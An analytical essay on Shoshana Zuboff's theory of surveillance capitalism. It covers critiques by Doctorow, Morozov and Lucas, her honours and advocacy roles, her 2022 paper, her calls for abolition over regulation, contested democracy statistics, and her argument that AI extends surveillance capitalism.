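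An interviewer from The Intercept told Zuboff that he had looked up the interests Facebook and Twitter ascribed to him and found them badly wrong. She replied that some predictions were clumsy and others uncannily precise, and that outsiders could not judge the range because they saw only what the companies let them see. She added that accuracy was "almost secondary", since the companies had no right to the data in the first place. This is a reasonable defence of her moral case, because reading someone's letters is wrong even if the reader misunderstands them. But it does not defend the claim that surveillance capitalists are taking away people's free will, which depends on their methods working.

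### Sales talk and monopoly

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist, focuses on this weakness in his short book *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*. He argues that critics such as Zuboff assume the big tech companies lie about everything except what they tell advertisers about how well their ads work. Advertisers spend heavily on these ads, but they could be buying them out of habit or because Google and Facebook leave them little choice.

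Doctorow thinks most of what looks like mind control is something more familiar, such as targeted selling, fraud or market dominance. Sellers of nappies have always gone to maternity wards, and online tracking lets them find new parents much more cheaply. The same tools can find people desperate enough to take a bad loan. If Google ranked a wrong figure for the length of the Brooklyn Bridge at the top of its results, many people would believe it, because Google dominates search, with more than 86 per cent of queries, and few users look past the first page.

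Cory Doctorow concludes that monopoly causes the surveillance and that governments should break up the companies. In a 2020 summary for Boing Boing, he adds that an industry of four or five firms can easily agree on what the law should be and has the money to get it, and that these firms keep customers by making it hard to leave.

Zuboff had already rejected this remedy in the 2019 book because breaking up a surveillance capitalist would, in her view, only produce several smaller ones. She also thinks Google does not fit the usual idea of a monopolist, because it gives services away to corner the supply of data instead of trying to raise prices.

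Doctorow compares Zuboff's theory to a ray gun from a 1950s comic, which makes it sound sillier than it is, although phrases such as "guaranteed outcomes" invite the comparison. His argument about persuasion is stronger than hers, but he does not fully answer her point about the remedy. Small advertising firms track people too, and if ten search engines competed for the same advertisers, each would have a reason to collect more data than its rivals. Breaking up Google would make it easier for users to leave, but they would still need an alternative that did not track them. The security expert Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, sided with both, since the business model and the monopolies each do separate damage.

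Zuboff has since moved a little closer to Doctorow. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022), she describes Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as having "oligopolistic control" over most digital communication. She had once hoped that Apple would lead the way to distributed capitalism.

### Profit and the idea of a surplus

Morozov argues that Zuboff relies too heavily on surveillance in her explanations and neglects capitalism. cristobalrn (2021) summarizes his case in detail, in Spanish, in *Capitalism’s new clothes*. Morozov distinguishes a modest version of her theory, which describes how Google and Facebook harm their users, from an ambitious one, in which surveillance capitalism has become the dominant economic order and follows its own laws. He thinks she asserts the ambitious version without proving it, and that where she lacks evidence she argues in a circle, claiming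 that companies gather data because surveillance capitalism requires them to.

He proposes the simpler explanation that technology companies, like others, want to secure long-term profits and collect data when it helps. Uber is his best example. It lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept paying for its expansion, apparently hoping it would outlast its competitors. Data helped Uber run the service, but a theory built on behavioural surplus does little to explain why anyone would finance those losses. Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-reader both to recommend books and to sell advertising, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Zuboff's two categories.

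The two theories also lead to different expectations. If profit is the motive, a company will move from advertising to renting out computing power when that pays better. Zuboff would have more trouble explaining such a move, at least if the drive to collect data comes before profit.

Zuboff can reply that she never denied the profit motive. She says that competition and profit-seeking continue under surveillance capitalism, which adds new requirements. That position is sensible and describes Google's early history well. But it makes surveillance capitalism one way of making money among several, which is close to Morozov's view and much less than a new economic order.

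He also worries, on political grounds, that a theory centred on what companies take from their users directs attention away from what they do to everyone else. He asks why people should worry more about a voice assistant listening in the kitchen than about the strict monitoring of workers in Amazon's warehouses. The question is awkward for Zuboff because her earlier book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, examined how computers were used to monitor workers.

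Lucas attacks the idea of a surplus. When Google records a search, it can use the same record to improve its results and to choose an advertisement. Using data does not use them up, so no particular quantity is left over. Zuboff's surplus is a second use of the same data. I think most readers would grant that this is correct, but her theory can survive the objection.

 She can define the problem by purpose, and object to companies using data for ends that the people concerned never agreed to.

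His argument about advertising is more damaging. Surveillance capitalists live on advertising, which is a cost to the companies that buy it, so they can grow only as far as other businesses can afford to pay them. That makes it hard to see how they could dominate the whole economy. Perfect control over consumers would not even be worth having, because if a household has a hundred dollars to spare and one advertiser is certain to get it, the others have no reason to bid. Google does better when several companies think they have a chance.

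### The part played by the state

Lucas also repeats his complaint about the 2002 book, that Zuboff neglects the state. This time she does discuss it, arguing that the attacks of 11 September 2001 ended a debate in Congress about privacy laws that might have stopped Google's methods early on, and that intelligence agencies then encouraged companies to collect data. But in her account the government mostly stands aside or helps. She keeps to this view in her 2022 article, calling surveillance capitalism "what happened when US democracy stood down".

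Lucas thinks this gets the history wrong. States gathered information about their populations long before computers existed, and processed it with punched-card machines well before Google. In the 1970s the American company TRW sold lenders data on tens of millions of consumers and also worked closely with the CIA. He finds it odd that a book about surveillance devotes so little space to Prism, the programme through which the National Security Agency obtained data from internet companies. Foster and McChesney had put this partnership between the state and companies at the centre of their 2014 article.

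He also thinks the state is the greater danger. An advertisement may persuade him to buy something, but he can walk away. He is more worried that the authorities could use the same data to track protesters and stop them before they become a threat. In his view, new laws on companies would not be enough, because the state that would have to pass them benefits from the surveillance.

The history supports Lucas on the origins of computer surveillance, and Zuboff's starting date of 2001 seems too simple. His point about danger does less damage to her argument. By her account, American agencies welcomed commercial data collection partly because it let them avoid the constitutional limits on collecting the data themselves. If so, a law that stopped companies from gathering the data would also leave less for the agencies to request.

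## Honours, public role and views on AI since 2019

Since 2019 Zuboff has campaigned for laws to stop companies from gathering personal data in the way her book describes. She has sat on the boards of privacy and children's rights groups, and since 2024 she has co-directed a research fellowship at Harvard. She argues that democracies should abolish the basic methods of surveillance capitalism, and regards AI as its continuation.

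### Awards and honorary degrees

The German publisher Axel Springer gave Zuboff its annual award in Berlin in 2019. The award is for people with a talent for innovation who "create and transform markets", shape culture and face their social responsibility, according to FIPP's *Jeff Bezos receives the Axel Springer Award 2018* (2018). The first recipient, in 2016, was Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, followed by Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, told Zuboff that at least two of the three played a major role in her book, and not exactly as role models, according to Business Insider's *Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff on Big Tech and democracy*.

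A 2014 exchange in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung helps explain the choice. Döpfner wrote there that his company was afraid of Google, and Zuboff published an essay in support. As a newspaper publisher competing with Google for advertising, the company had a commercial reason to favour her argument, though that has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

At the Axel Springer Award ceremony, she called for European AI, 5G and cloud computing technology, better digital education, and rules for companies that handle data, according to the University of Almería's *Shoshana Zuboff winner of the Axel Springer Award*. If the summary is accurate, her message then was much milder than it is now.

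Zuboff received two awards from privacy specialists in 2021. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection regulators, made her the first winner of its Giovanni Buttarelli Award, which commemorates a former European Data Protection Supervisor, for her "exceptional contribution to international data protection and privacy". In November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award. This was less of an outside recognition, because she had joined EPIC's board four years earlier. EPIC (2021) praised her for exposing the dangers of surveillance and leading calls for reform. She told the audience that advocates had once aimed to protect privacy and now had to "wrest it back from those who have stolen it".

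EPIC's profile of Zuboff also lists honorary degrees from the University of Amsterdam, Copenhagen Business School, the University of Lucerne and McGill University. The University of Amsterdam (2020) announced its degree that December. Its rector, Karen Maex, praised Zuboff's "lifelong commitment to scrutinising and exposing the social impact of technology" and her ability to explain how technology, economics and politics come together.

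Sources conflict on the date of the McGill degree. A Harvard biography posted with a May 2022 video already includes it (Zuboff, 2022), but McGill Reporter's *McGill announces Honorary Degree recipients* (2024) lists her as receiving a Doctor of Science at the engineering faculty's ceremony on 30 May 2024. McGill's own date is the better one. Perhaps the university had offered the degree earlier, or someone at Harvard updated the biography later.

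McGill credited Zuboff with predicting the computer revolution at work, digital services tailored to the individual and the surveillance economy. Crediting her with predicting the last is generous, because by her own account Google had relied on behavioural surplus since 2001, more than ten years before she described it.

### Boards and the Harvard fellowship

In September 2020 Zuboff joined the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics that the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr had helped bring together. Facebook was setting up its own Oversight Board to review decisions about which posts to remove, but that board had not yet heard a case, and the American presidential election was weeks away. The critics had no formal power. They met online and publicly demanded that Facebook take down posts inciting violence and refuse advertisements about the election result until there was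 a clear winner.

From 2020 to 2025 she was also a director of the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that works on children's rights online. It had campaigned for Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, under which online services should collect only the data about a child that they need for the part of the service the child is using.

Her longest-running post has been at EPIC. She joined its board of directors in 2017, as EPIC announced at the time, became chair-elect in January 2022 and chaired the board for the 2023–2024 term. The privacy scholar Ari Waldman, who was chair-elect under her, now chairs the board, according to UC Irvine School of Law's *Ari Waldman*. EPIC's outdated profile of Zuboff still lists her as chair.

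EPIC is small compared with its opponents. EPIC (2025) reports spending about $3.4 million in 2024, when its staff filed court briefs, testified to legislators and helped pass a strong privacy law in Maryland. A board chair oversees such work and lends it her name, so the Maryland law should not be credited to Zuboff personally.

Zuboff directs a fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government, with Mathias Risse, a philosopher who heads the school's human rights centre, now called the Carr-Ryan Center. Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* (2024) reported the launch of the fellowship, which is titled "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?". It took over an existing programme on technology and human rights that had brought together 10 to 15 fellows a year.

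Fellows include academics, lawyers, journalists and human rights advocates. For one academic year they meet online twice a month to discuss one another's research, and come to Harvard once a semester. The first group also wrote a series of blog posts, which Zuboff introduced in *Notes from the New Frontier of Power* as new knowledge from a global contest between surveillance capitalism and democracy. The fellowships are unpaid apart from help with travel, which presumably favours people who already have a salary or a sabbatical.

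Applicants need a project that connects to Zuboff's 2019 book, her 2022 paper or Risse's book on political theory. The Harvard Kennedy School description of the fellowship states that a society can have surveillance capitalism or democracy but "cannot have both". This is a sensible way to build a school of thought, and fellows from several professions may well find evidence that Zuboff lacks. But someone who doubted the main claim would probably not apply, so the programme is unlikely to test it, just as her 1988 book was never tested.

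### The 2022 paper

In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022), published in the journal Organization Theory, Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalism and democracy cannot coexist. She treats them as rival orders in a "death match" over which will govern. The paper focuses on institutions, whereas her 2019 book was mainly about what companies do to individuals.

Zuboff divides the history of surveillance capitalism into four stages, each of which makes the next possible. Companies first secretly take data about people and treat it as their property, which destroys privacy. The data, computers and AI specialists then become concentrated in a few firms, which know far more about the public than the public knows about them. In the third stage, these firms use their knowledge to influence behaviour from a distance, and her main example is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In the fourth, they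 control so much of the digital infrastructure that they can overrule governments. At every stage, she looks for a new way of making money, a power that companies take over from government and a new harm to society.

Zuboff argues that disinformation results from companies taking people's data. A company that earns money from data wants people to keep posting and clicking, and a false post can serve this purpose as well as a true one. She calls the resulting indifference to meaning "blindness by design". Hiring moderators to remove falsehoods addresses a late effect but not the cause. She concludes that governments have to stop companies from taking the data in the first place, and that regulating the later stages cannot work.

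This theory is more useful than a list of complaints about technology companies because legislators can use it to decide where to start. But the later stages may have other causes. WhatsApp carried a great deal of political misinformation in India and Brazil in 2018, when it had no advertisements and its encryption prevented the company from reading messages. People forwarded false stories because they believed or enjoyed them, and ending data extraction would have done little to stop that.

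The two main examples are also open to dispute. Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that Trump's 2016 campaign had marked 3.5 million Black Americans for "deterrence", meaning it hoped they would not vote. Black turnout fell in 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and the campaign's files cannot show how many people its advertisements dissuaded from voting.

During the pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that let phones warn their owners of contact with an infected person. They refused to support apps that sent the record of contacts to a central government database. Zuboff is right that two companies dictated terms to elected governments, and this should worry even people who agree with the terms. But many privacy researchers wanted the companies' design because it kept the data away from the state. The companies used their power to limit surveillance, which is hard to reconcile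 with Zuboff's account of that power as a product of surveillance.

### The fusion scenario

Critics had complained that Zuboff neglected the state, and she has since given it a larger part in her work. In their call for 2025–26 fellows, Risse and Zuboff describe what she calls the fusion scenario, in which a state with authoritarian leanings merges its power with the data-gathering capacities of the largest technology companies. The companies have a motive to cooperate because they want to escape laws that would restrict their data collection, and the government gains knowledge of its citizens that it could not easily gather itself. Risse and Zuboff wrote that these conditions were no longer theoretical and were emerging "at an accelerated rate".

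The fusion scenario changes her theory more than she acknowledges. In 2019 she carefully distinguished instrumentarian power, which is indifferent to what people believe, from totalitarian power, which relies on terror. The scenario leads to a "data-driven totalitarianism", so instrumentarian power now prepares the way for totalitarian power. That brings her close to Rob Lucas, who thought the real danger was what the authorities could do with commercial data.

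American police and intelligence agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers, which lets them avoid the warrant they might otherwise need, and EPIC has pressed the federal government to restrict the practice. These purchases document part of the scenario, but they fall far short of fusion, because the agencies are customers and a company can refuse to sell or fight a government in court. To show that fusion was under way, Zuboff would need evidence that companies were giving the government access or political help in return for protection from the law.

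### Regulation and abolition

On 16 October 2025, Zuboff joined the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil for *Surveillance Capitalism, Power, and our Democratic Future*, a Harvard Kennedy School public discussion. Zuboff told the audience that "we have to abolish—not just regulate" the mechanisms of surveillance capitalism, according to Yoder, who wrote up the event for the school. She would start by abolishing the secret taking of data on a massive scale and the rule that companies own whatever they take. She traced the problem to a 1997 Clinton administration paper on the internet and argued that every major American policy since had repeated its formula that the private sector must lead.

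She had made the same point to John Naughton in 2019, when she compared giving people ownership of their data to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old should work in a factory instead of asking whether the child should be there at all.

She nevertheless supports regulation. In The Irish Times' *‘Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie’* (2023), she wanted the European Union's new digital laws and Britain's online safety bill to be stepping stones. The EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, place duties on large platforms over harmful content and fair competition. In *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher* (Nagovitch, 2025), an interview for the Spanish newspaper El País, she applauded Europe's efforts and urged it not to give in to pressure from President Trump. She wants Europe to enforce the laws it has and then go further.

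This is consistent if regulation can lead to abolition, and one type of rule might. Data minimisation means that a company may collect only the data it needs to provide the service a person has asked for. Behavioural surplus is by definition data beyond what the service needs, so a strict version of the rule would ban collecting it. Maryland's law and the British code for children both move in this direction. Regulating surveillance capitalism may therefore be closer to abolishing it than Zuboff's language suggests.

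Much would depend on who decides what a service needs. Meta, which owns Facebook, told European regulators that personalised advertising was part of the service it had promised its users. The Irish regulator rejected this in January 2023 and fined the company €390 million. Meta kept the advertisements on a different legal basis and later let Europeans choose between accepting them and paying a subscription. Zuboff could fairly compare this with Street View, where Google made concessions and carried on. But Meta did have to abandon successive legal arguments under a privacy law that was not designed to abolish its business.

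### Democracy and causality

Zuboff told the Harvard audience that the share of the world's population living in democracies fell from 51 per cent in 2004 to 28 per cent in 2024. "This is causality," she said. Yoder gives no source for the figures, but the second matches an estimate by V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, that 72 per cent of people lived in autocracies in 2024.

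V-Dem asks country experts to rate things like the fairness of elections and press freedom. It uses the ratings to class each country as a democracy or an autocracy, then counts the country's whole population under that label. Reclassifying one large country near the boundary can therefore change the total a lot. India has almost 18 per cent of the world's people, and V-Dem moved it from democracy to "electoral autocracy" in the late 2010s, which accounts for about three-quarters of the 23-point fall.

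V-Dem had serious reasons for the change, including pressure on journalists and government critics. Other researchers set the threshold differently, and the Economist Intelligence Unit still classes India as a flawed democracy. It counted 45 per cent of the world's population as living in some form of democracy in 2024. Most of the main indices show a decline in democracy, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the method.

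Even a perfect measure would show only that democracy declined during the same twenty years in which surveillance capitalism spread. The period also included a financial crisis, several wars and the growing power of China. To show that one caused the other, Zuboff would need to show that democracy declined after surveillance capitalism spread, and declined more where it spread further. The Nordic countries make this difficult because they remain among the most democratic in the world even though nearly everyone there uses the big platforms. She would also have to separate the effects of data extraction from those of the internet in general.

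There is better evidence for the weaker claim that digital media has mixed effects on democracy. In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 studies and found that digital media use was linked to lower political trust and greater polarisation, especially in established democracies, but also to more political participation and knowledge, particularly in emerging ones. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections became somewhat less polarised on political issues but knew less about the news.

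So social media probably does democratic politics some harm and some good, but the claim that it caused most of a worldwide decline in democracy goes much further. O'Neil, who was on the same panel, said that part of the problem was that nobody was measuring the harm, and Zuboff's figures don't appear to measure it either.

### AI as surveillance capitalism

Zuboff told El País that AI is "surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand", and that it is based on theft. Companies trained large AI models on huge quantities of writing and pictures, mostly without asking the creators. Zuboff sees this as a repeat of what Google did with search records. In both cases, she argues, a company took something that nobody had yet claimed and declared it a corporate asset.

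The law partly supports her charge of theft. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, could train them on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. "Theft" is a fair word for the pirated books, but for the rest it is a moral judgement that courts have not generally shared.

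Zuboff's theory concerns companies taking information that people wanted to keep private, such as a search for a divorce lawyer. It applies to AI most clearly when companies keep and use what people type into a chatbot. A published novel is a different case, because the novelist wanted people to read it and objects to a company using it without payment.

Whether Zuboff's description of surveillance capitalism fits an AI company depends largely on how the company earns its money. Google and Meta still get most of their revenue from advertising and use AI to improve it, so the description fits them. OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly sold subscriptions and charged businesses for using their models. Subscribers pay for help with tasks such as writing an essay or a computer program, so the company doesn't need to sell predictions of what they will do next.

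Paid AI assistants look more like the arrangement Zuboff and James Maxmin hoped for in *The Support Economy* (2002), because the user is the paying customer. David, the book's fictional adviser, had too little time for each family, but an AI assistant does not have that limit. *The Support Economy* may describe the paid part of the AI business better than *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* does.

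Advertising could change that. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, and promised never to sell their data to advertisers. Eric Schmidt had given the same assurance about Google in the speech that started Zuboff's research in 2012. If OpenAI keeps records of conversations to choose advertisements, those records are behavioural surplus as Zuboff defines it, and probably more revealing than a search history. Her account of AI is therefore a reasonable warning about where the business could go, but in 2026 it was not a good description of how the specialist AI companies earned most of their money.

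Zuboff objects to who owns AI and how companies obtain the data. Her objection would hold even if every system did what its makers intended, so it is separate from the worry that people could lose control of AI.

### The next book

Zuboff told El País in December 2025 that she hoped to publish her next book in 2026. Profile Books, her British publisher, lists it without a title for publication on 18 March 2027.

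The publisher's description closely follows the 2022 paper, presenting surveillance capitalism and democracy as locked in a "zero-sum death match" over who will rule the digital century. The publisher also promises a case for new institutions, rights and laws. Her recent work most needs these proposals, since she has explained why she wants abolition in much more detail than how a government would carry it out.
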